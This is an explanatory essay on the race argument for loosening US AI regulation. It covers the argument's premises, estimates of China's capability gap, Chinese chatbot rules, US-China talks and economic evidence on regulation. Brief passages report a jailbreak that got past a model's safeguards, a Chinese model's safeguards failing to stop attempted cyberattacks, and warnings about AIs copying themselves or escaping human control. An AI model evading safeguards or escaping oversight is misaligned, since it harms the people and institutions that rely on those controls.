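# Strategic-competition arguments for delaying or loosening AI regulation

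## What the argument says and what it must assume

The strategic-competition argument for looser AI regulation, or the race argument for short, holds that a country should delay, weaken or override rules on AI because a rival state would otherwise take the lead in the technology. The country is usually the United States and the rival China. Companies and politicians have used the argument to oppose safety testing, privacy law, antitrust bills and state legislation, and to call for faster construction of data centers.

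The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's AI program, opens with one official statement of the argument. The United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, the White House wrote, and whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits." A government web page also titled *AI Action Plan* carries nearly the same sentences, with "security" in place of "military." These sentences do not mention regulation. It takes several further steps to conclude that a particular rule should not pass, and a person can accept that there is a race and still reject any of those steps.

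### Five premises and a conclusion

At full strength the argument needs all of the following:

1. The contest premise: the rival is close behind or ahead, and being first brings a large advantage.
2. The asymmetry premise: the rival will not bind its own developers with comparable rules.
3. The cost premise: regulation slows developers enough to change who leads.
4. The priority premise: what the country gains by leading outweighs the harm that looser rules allow.
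5. The sequence premise: the country can add rules later, once its lead is secure, at acceptable cost.

Therefore the country should delay, loosen or override the rule in question.

Few proponents state all five together, but each premise has someone on record for it.

The Action Plan's opening lines assert the contest premise. A more dramatic version, known as "decisive strategic advantage", circulated in Washington during the Biden years. It holds that whoever first builds an AI with general human-level abilities will gain lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, traces its spread among officials. The argument requires both that the rival is close and that finishing first is much better than finishing second. If the rival is years behind, a rule that delays development by some months doesn't change who leads. If the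 rival is close but second place is nearly as good as first, as it was for most countries that adopted electricity, taking the risk gains little.

The argument assumes asymmetry, meaning that regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, stated this most plainly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same," as Transformer reports. If China did do the same, both countries would slow down and the gap between them would stay roughly the same. An opponent could still object, perhaps rightly, that the rule is expensive, but that objection doesn't depend on competition with China.

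The premise that regulation hinders American AI companies appears in two presidential orders. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in December, President Trump wrote that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, credits the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Nearly every rule hinders someone, but the argument holds only if a rule hinders American companies enough to change which country leads. Otherwise, the United States can adopt the rule and keep its lead.

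Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, stated the priority premise in an essay against AI safety regulation: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* describes a school of foreign-policy thought that rests on two similar premises. The first is that competition with China is zero-sum and depends on technological superiority, which is close to the contest premise. The second is that national security outranks domestic concerns such as civil rights and competitive markets, which is the priority premise in general form. Without the priority premise, the other four premises can all be true and the rule can still be a good idea. Countries accept slower drug approval in exchange for safer drugs, and they could accept slower AI development in exchange for safer AI.

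The priority premise has a better defense than Andreessen's ranking of risks. A safety rule that binds only American firms does nothing about a dangerous model built in China. If the rule gives China the lead, a developer that American regulators cannot reach may still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. In September 2026, Trump made the related claim that winning would itself help to address the risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

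The sequence premise is mostly implied by phrases about timing. The Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," and the December 2025 order places the country in "the earliest days of this technological revolution." The order promises a national standard but gives no date or size of lead at which the early days would end. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the contest premise, because if the race stays close, the lead never becomes secure. Without the sequence premise, the alternative to a rule now is no rule at all, or one so late that the delay does far more harm, and that greater harm must be weighed against the benefits of waiting. Someone who wants a permanent exemption can do without this premise, but must then rely much more on the priority premise.

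A line of algebra shows how the pieces fit. Let *p* be the amount by which a rule raises the probability that the rival ends up leading, *V* what the country loses if that happens, and *H* the harm that the rule would prevent. The race argument defeats the rule when

*p* × *V* > *H*

The contest premise makes *V* large and keeps the race close enough for *p* to matter. The asymmetry and cost premises determine how big *p* is. The sequence premise shrinks *H*, because the country gives up the rule's protection only until the later rule arrives. The priority premise is the inequality itself. Trump's phrase from the same September 2026 remarks, "Whoever wins AI wins," is a claim about *V* alone, and a rule with a *p* of zero does not set the country back in the race, however large *V* is.

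### What people use it to justify

Delay is the mildest of the three conclusions people draw. On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an AI order, saying that nothing should "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a version twelve days later. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the shelved draft nearly identical to the signed one, while *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the signed text a scaled-back version.

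People also use the argument to weaken a rule or win an exemption from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says Mark Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors." Transformer reports that OpenAI later gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on the text used to train models.

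The remaining use of the argument is to stop another level of government from making the rule. This use needs an extra step, because overriding the states does not necessarily mean less regulation. In the December 2025 order, the White House objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." Even fifty lenient laws could form a patchwork, so the objection is to variation, which one strict national law would remove. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would both override state laws and regulate developers. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, in Law360, describes a bipartisan House draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks while barring state laws aimed at model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state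 AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The argument also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, almost any rule harms competitiveness too much. In the weak version, legislators should design rules with competition in mind and choose the least burdensome rule that does the job. Superville and Tang report a fair example of the weak version from September 2026, when House Speaker Mike Johnson asked for "some guardrails, some safety measures" while insisting that the country not "lose our edge." The Action Plan also has a clause that fits the weak version, which would leave states free to pass "prudent laws" as long as these do not hold innovation back too much.

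Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, attributes the strong version to the White House and its allies, describing them as "lonely in their insistence" on acceleration without government ground rules. That seems right about the direction of policy, though Trump's own remarks that month allowed for some guardrails, without details. The weak version is hard to disagree with, and for that reason it can only justify asking drafters to look for a less burdensome rule, not rejecting a rule outright. A speaker who defends the weak version but votes against every proposed rule is relying on the strong version and should provide evidence for it.

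### Models, data centers and the division of powers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Rules on the most dangerous capabilities usually target frontier models, which also determine who is ahead in the race, so the race argument applies most strongly to them.

Developers build and run these models in data centers, large buildings full of computer chips with the power supply and cooling to keep them working. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it while it processes vast amounts of text and other data, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires fresh computation, so demand for chips keeps rising with use after training ends. A data center needs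 heavy power lines to supply the chips with electricity, and often a good deal of water for cooling, because the chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat.

Here the race argument affects particular towns as well as federal policy. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and that permitting rules make it almost impossible to build fast enough. Residents, meanwhile, worry about farmland, water and electricity bills.

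The U.S. Constitution divides the power to decide such things between Congress and the states. It gives Congress a list of powers, including power over commerce between the states, and leaves the states a general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. This is called preemption, a term that also covers any other case in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when federal rules already cover the whole field.

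A president cannot overturn a state statute by executive order, which is a directive to federal agencies. The December 2025 order therefore relies on lawsuits, conditions on grants and a request for legislation. Congress could override state laws directly, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025).

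Cities and counties get their powers from their state, and the legislature can usually overrule them, although some state constitutions protect a degree of local self-rule. Their main power over data centers is control of land use, through zoning and building permits. State utility commissions typically set the rates that households pay for electricity, and federal agencies issue some of the environmental permits.

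### What different surveys can prove

Claims about how the public responds to the race argument rest on four kinds of survey. An ordinary poll asks a sample of people the same question. If it forces them to choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China, it can show how many prefer each, but it cannot show whether mentioning China changed anyone's answer, because everyone heard the same words. In a message test, the pollster reads out arguments and asks whether each makes people more or less supportive. The answers are people's own reports of their reactions, and those who already like a project tend to call every argument for it convincing. In a survey experiment, the researcher gives randomly chosen groups different texts, such as one with a sentence about China and one without, and can attribute any difference in answers larger than chance would explain to that sentence. In a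 conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, such as the number of jobs, the effect on bills and the stated national purpose, and the researcher uses their choices to estimate how much each feature matters relative to the others. Both experiments establish cause only within a questionnaire. The effect may fade within days, and respondents are not facing a real project.

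### One rule, traced through

Suppose Congress required developers to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and to wait 30 days for the results before release. Real proposals have come close to this. California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests before release, and in 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

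The harm from a delay depends on how large a country's lead is and what the lead is for. A 30-day wait leaves American developers five months ahead if they lead by six months, but puts them behind if they lead by three weeks. A country that wants the most customers loses something with each month off the market. A country that wants the most capable system for its own laboratories or armed forces loses much less, because the developer already has the model during testing.

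The American handicap is the difference between the delays American and Chinese developers face. If an American check takes 30 days and a Chinese check takes 20, the handicap is 10 days.

If a company trains its next model while the current one is in a 30-day test, its whole release schedule moves back by 30 days, and later tests add no further delay. The delays add up, reaching 180 days over six releases, only if each new model has to wait for the last one's release. Skipping the test can also lead to delays. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models after a reported jailbreak, meaning that users had got past the safeguards. The company had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). It is unknown whether testing before release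 would have caught that flaw.

The next issue is priority, which depends on what the test would catch. The same report traces the June order to concern over Mythos, an Anthropic model able to expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. A month's warning could let a hospital repair its systems before attackers have the tool. The warning helps much less if a Chinese developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime, and a supporter of the race argument should press that point.

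Whether testing requirements can wait depends on how developers release their models. A testing law passed next year could cover every model released from then on. Officials could also order earlier models back for testing if companies run them on their own servers. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify, and once thousands of people hold copies, a later law cannot bring them back.

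## How close China is, what it is aiming for, and how it regulates AI

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimate depends on which abilities an evaluator tests and how it converts test scores into months. That gap makes China a close rival, but a single 30-day delay of the kind described above would not put it ahead.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has the longest record of the gap. Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from 2026 mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. This comparison reasonably approximates the gap between the countries because the best open-weight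 models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks. Epoch AI (2026) compared the general ability of open and closed models over the first months of the year, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compared their hacking skills alone in October. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) worked out a figure for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16.

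| Period | Evaluator | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | about 8 |
| June 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and the frontier, hacking | 4 to 7 |
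| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the frontier, general ability | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and the frontier, hacking | 6 to 7 |

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months on November 27, pointing to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

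### From test scores to months

Epoch AI first puts all models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these values for many models and benchmarks at once by finding the ones that best reproduce the observed scores. This lets it compare two models that were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

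The next step is to find when the leading models reached the rival's current score. Using preliminary results, scaling01 calculated a score of about 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had come out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models, which reduce the effect of individual release dates, gave a gap of about six months.

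This is a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap is the time until the rival reaches the leader's current score. With Mythos Preview as the target, which Anthropic had launched to selected users in April, scaling01 put that gap at about 11 months. The two gaps differ because American models had been improving faster. The forward-looking gap matters more for the race argument, since a legislator considering a delay wants to know how soon China would have what American developers have now. It is also a forecast and much less certain, with a 90% band from under nine months to over 14.

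When an American model sets a new record, China has further to go to catch up, but the backward-looking gap doesn't change. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on November 9, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI has measured the frontier's pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

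The estimated gap can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the arithmetic. On the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 was strong in both. It was weak elsewhere, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

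The day after K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as resetting the race overnight. Within a week, the British and American institutes had tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, so a group with modest skills could use it against a badly defended business.

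Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% for June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. 박 (2026) reported from South Korea, in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*, that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index that month, three points behind the best American model.

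None of these contradicts a gap of six months. Scores bunch together near the top of an index that stops at 100, and a percentage can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores are rising. The conversion rate varies even on Epoch AI's open-ended scale. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was eight points. At the usual 14 points a year, that would be seven months, but it worked out at four, presumably because the frontier was rising faster than usual.

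All the estimates also compare released models, and American companies may hold back their best. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before its limited launch. Distillation also makes the estimates harder to interpret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, Chinese developers may find it much easier to follow than to overtake. The United States would also struggle to lengthen its lead just by moving faster, because each new American model would give Chinese developers a better one to learn from.

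### Chips and money

The gap in computing power is much wider. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China, whose main domestic supplier is Huawei. AI chips depend on fast, high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia an overall advantage in computing power of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028.

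The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, similarly finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Imports could quickly narrow the gap. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China already gets some chips through smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

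Chinese developers have stayed only months behind with so few chips by concentrating on efficiency and seeing from American releases which directions work. But chips are also needed to run models after training. A country that has the same model but a tenth of the chips can run far fewer copies of it, at lower speed, and capability scores don't measure this. The American lead would be much bigger if measured by the work each country's AI systems can do in a day than it is on Epoch AI's index.

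The difference in private money is also large. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest index, according to Caixin Global. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to Transformer. Private investment understates the Chinese effort because it leaves out state funds. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to state support for Chinese developers.

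These figures weaken one use of the race argument. If the American lead rests mainly on chips and capital, the government can use export policy to protect that lead without loosening safety rules at home.

### What China wants from AI

People who follow Chinese policy disagree about whether Beijing expects the first to build human-level AI to gain lasting dominance, or expects AI to spread gradually through the economy.

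In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American officials have read Chinese policy as a bid for supremacy ever since. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). On this view, China's current planning documents matter little, because its leaders will race to build AGI once they grasp what it could do, and a country that waits for proof will act too late.

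Others think this projects American ideas onto China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The State Council issued it in August 2025 with a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", and Graham Webster of Stanford sees little of the American story in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and changes history.

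The Chinese government's use of its chips supports this reading. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably pool its scarce computing power in one or two projects, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence," though they think an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one.

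Some evidence from 2026 points the other way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), almost twice as many as the largest earlier open-weight model, so Moonshot was plainly competing on scale as well as efficiency. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI.

In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is hard to reconcile with the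 claim that Chinese policymakers think of AI as something like electricity. But it doesn't prove that they have joined a race to superintelligence, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason either to build superintelligence first or to stop anyone from building it.

Even if the diffusion reading is right, the US and China are still competing, but for customers. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. The House Homeland Security Committee describes China's free release of models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment. The chairmen's point about adoption is reasonable, since Huxiu's translation gives prices for Chinese models up to 17 times lower than those of comparable American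 ones. But the committee attributes that adoption to the lack of an American open-weight alternative with similar price and performance. A law requiring tests for dangerous abilities would have little effect on a price difference that large.

### What a Chinese developer must do to release a chatbot

China has regulated chatbots earlier and more heavily than the United States, which is a problem for the asymmetry premise. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies.

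Training data must come from lawful sources. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which spelled out how developers can meet their obligations, and a similar national standard took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer samples each source of text and discards the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of these questions.

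The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot that avoids every political subject fails.

After testing, the developer files with the CAC through its provincial office. The filing requirement applies to any service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The filing contains a security assessment, the test questions and the list of blocked keywords, and officials can run their own tests. A separate rule requires the company to register its algorithm and gives officials 30 working days to process a complete application, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for the security review. A company that builds its product on someone else's approved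 model completes a simpler registration with the province. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services that had completed the full filing.

After the chatbot is released, the provider is legally responsible for what it writes, as a publisher would be. When illegal content appears, the provider has to stop it, adjust the model and report it. Since September 2025 the provider has also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a marker in the file's metadata that other platforms can detect.

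In the United States, no federal law requires approval before a chatbot's release, and the review in the June 2026 order is voluntary. China therefore regulates the release of consumer chatbots more strictly than the United States does, contrary to the premise of the race argument.

Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that these are mostly censorship rules. The Interim Measures exempt research, internal use and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model, however powerful, without filing anything. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says rather than what it could help someone do. UK AISI and CAISI found in tests that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it resisted manipulation better than other Chinese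 open-weight models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards.

In September 2025 the standards committee published a framework that discusses loss of control over AI and the risks of open-weight release, but compliance is voluntary. None of these rules clearly requires developers to test whether their models can help with hacking or biological weapons, as an American law might. The asymmetry premise is therefore wrong about chatbots as consumer products but closer to right about the dangers that American safety bills usually address.

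### Lenient enforcement and the missing general law

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese AI rules look stricter than they are. Regulators softened the Interim Measures before adopting them. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, given them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and set specific fines. The final text calls for companies to take effective steps to improve their data, and drops the three-month limit and the fines.

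Chinese court decisions on AI vary. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in a picture that a user had made with AI, a ruling Zhang reads as encouragement to the industry. A few months later the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

Local governments have reasons to be lenient, because they compete for AI companies and their officials handle the first stage of the filings. Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation lets agencies list minor violations that they will not punish. Shenzhen's regulation of the same year lets companies try out low-risk products that no national standard covers yet, provided the products meet international standards.

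The Chinese state tends to be strict about political content, fraud and impersonation, but relaxed about copyright and the general conduct of companies it wants to succeed. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) acted against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.

China has also put off a general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Lawmakers instead added a short provision to the Cybersecurity Law that provides for research support, better ethics rules and risk monitoring. On November 3, 2026, the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the Chinese outlet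 ifeng. Such standards could apply to training, which the current rules largely do not cover. However, legislators in Washington would be right to wait for the text, because Beijing has promised an AI law before.

### The same argument in Chinese

Zhang argues that China regulates AI companies leniently because the state also funds them, buys from them, and needs them to keep up with the United States. Rivalry between the two countries is thus a reason for light rules in China as well as in America. Zhang thinks light regulation could give Chinese companies a short-term edge over American and European ones, but could also make China react late to dangers and perhaps suffer serious accidents.

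Chinese opponents of AI regulation can cite American policy to support their case. *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance, came out in July 2025 while AI experts were meeting in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America who attended, told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

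So the asymmetry premise can be partly self-fulfilling. If each government loosens its rules because it expects the other's to stay loose, both predictions will prove correct, even if both governments would have preferred stricter rules in both countries. To avoid this, each has to give the other some reason to expect restraint.

### The talks of autumn 2026

For most of the period since 2025, cooperation on AI between the United States and China took place among researchers. Scientists from both countries had agreed at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University maintain a joint glossary of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes these contacts as surviving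 a collapse of cooperation between the governments, and suggests that an official framework might not emerge under the Trump administration.

That forecast soon looked too gloomy. In mid-September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described two countries that were still racing while voicing concerns. Later that month, after a summit, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can be useful even to rivals that don't trust each other, because if an AI system attacked a power grid on its own, both governments would want it known that nobody had ordered the attack.

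Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. This was a considerable change of tone for Bessent, who had written earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

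The talks are evidence against the claim that China would never discuss restraint, which some American opponents of regulation treat as obvious. They are much weaker evidence that China will impose binding rules on its AI developers. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The agreement, as Voice of America described it, covers military decisions. Neither government has said it will require companies to test models before release because the other has promised to do the same.

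## How much regulation slows AI development

An American rule changes who leads in AI only if it slows American companies considerably. Economists have good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, but most of that evidence concerns small firms and start-ups, not the few companies that build frontier models. The state laws written for frontier companies mainly require documents and incident reports, which take them little time. A law that made every new model wait for approval could slow them far more, and in the worst case would erase a four-month lead in about a year.

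### How a rule can slow a developer

There are at least five ways this can happen:

- Staff spend time on tests, reports and legal advice. Much of this cost is the same for a company of any size, so it weighs most on small firms.
- A company has to hold back a finished product. This matters most at the frontier, where a lead lasts only months.
- Nobody is sure what a rule requires, so companies wait or design cautiously. Large companies suffer from this too, but they can afford lawyers and can press regulators for an answer.
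- States impose different requirements. Frontier developers sell everywhere and so meet all of them, while small firms often fall under an exemption.
- Investors keep their money back, or founders never start. The companies now in the lead have already raised their money, so this mostly affects newcomers, including any that might have overtaken them.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many companies stop growing just below that size. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how the rules affect patenting.

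They first found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others for many reasons, so they also looked at how firms respond when demand grows in their export markets. Firms usually patent more when this happens, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought the extra obligations.

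Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. They estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones, because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a success big enough to make crossing it worthwhile.

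That evidence is about as good as evidence on regulation gets, but it doesn't tell us much about frontier AI. The leading developers passed 50 employees long ago, and the fear of losing the race isn't about incremental patents. The finding about thresholds is more useful. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenue of at least $500 million a year. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that companies building on other developers' models are exempt. A company earning $490 million could in principle stay small to avoid the heavier duties, as French firms do, but only if those duties cost more than the growth is worth.

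### Apps, start-ups and European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. The lost launches included apps that would have become popular, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total.

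The size of GDPR's effect on app exits is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study by Janßen and colleagues had no control group of similar apps unaffected by the law, and that it probably overstates how many apps left the market. Such a group is hard to find because GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data, wherever they are based. Some of the loss was certainly real, though. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

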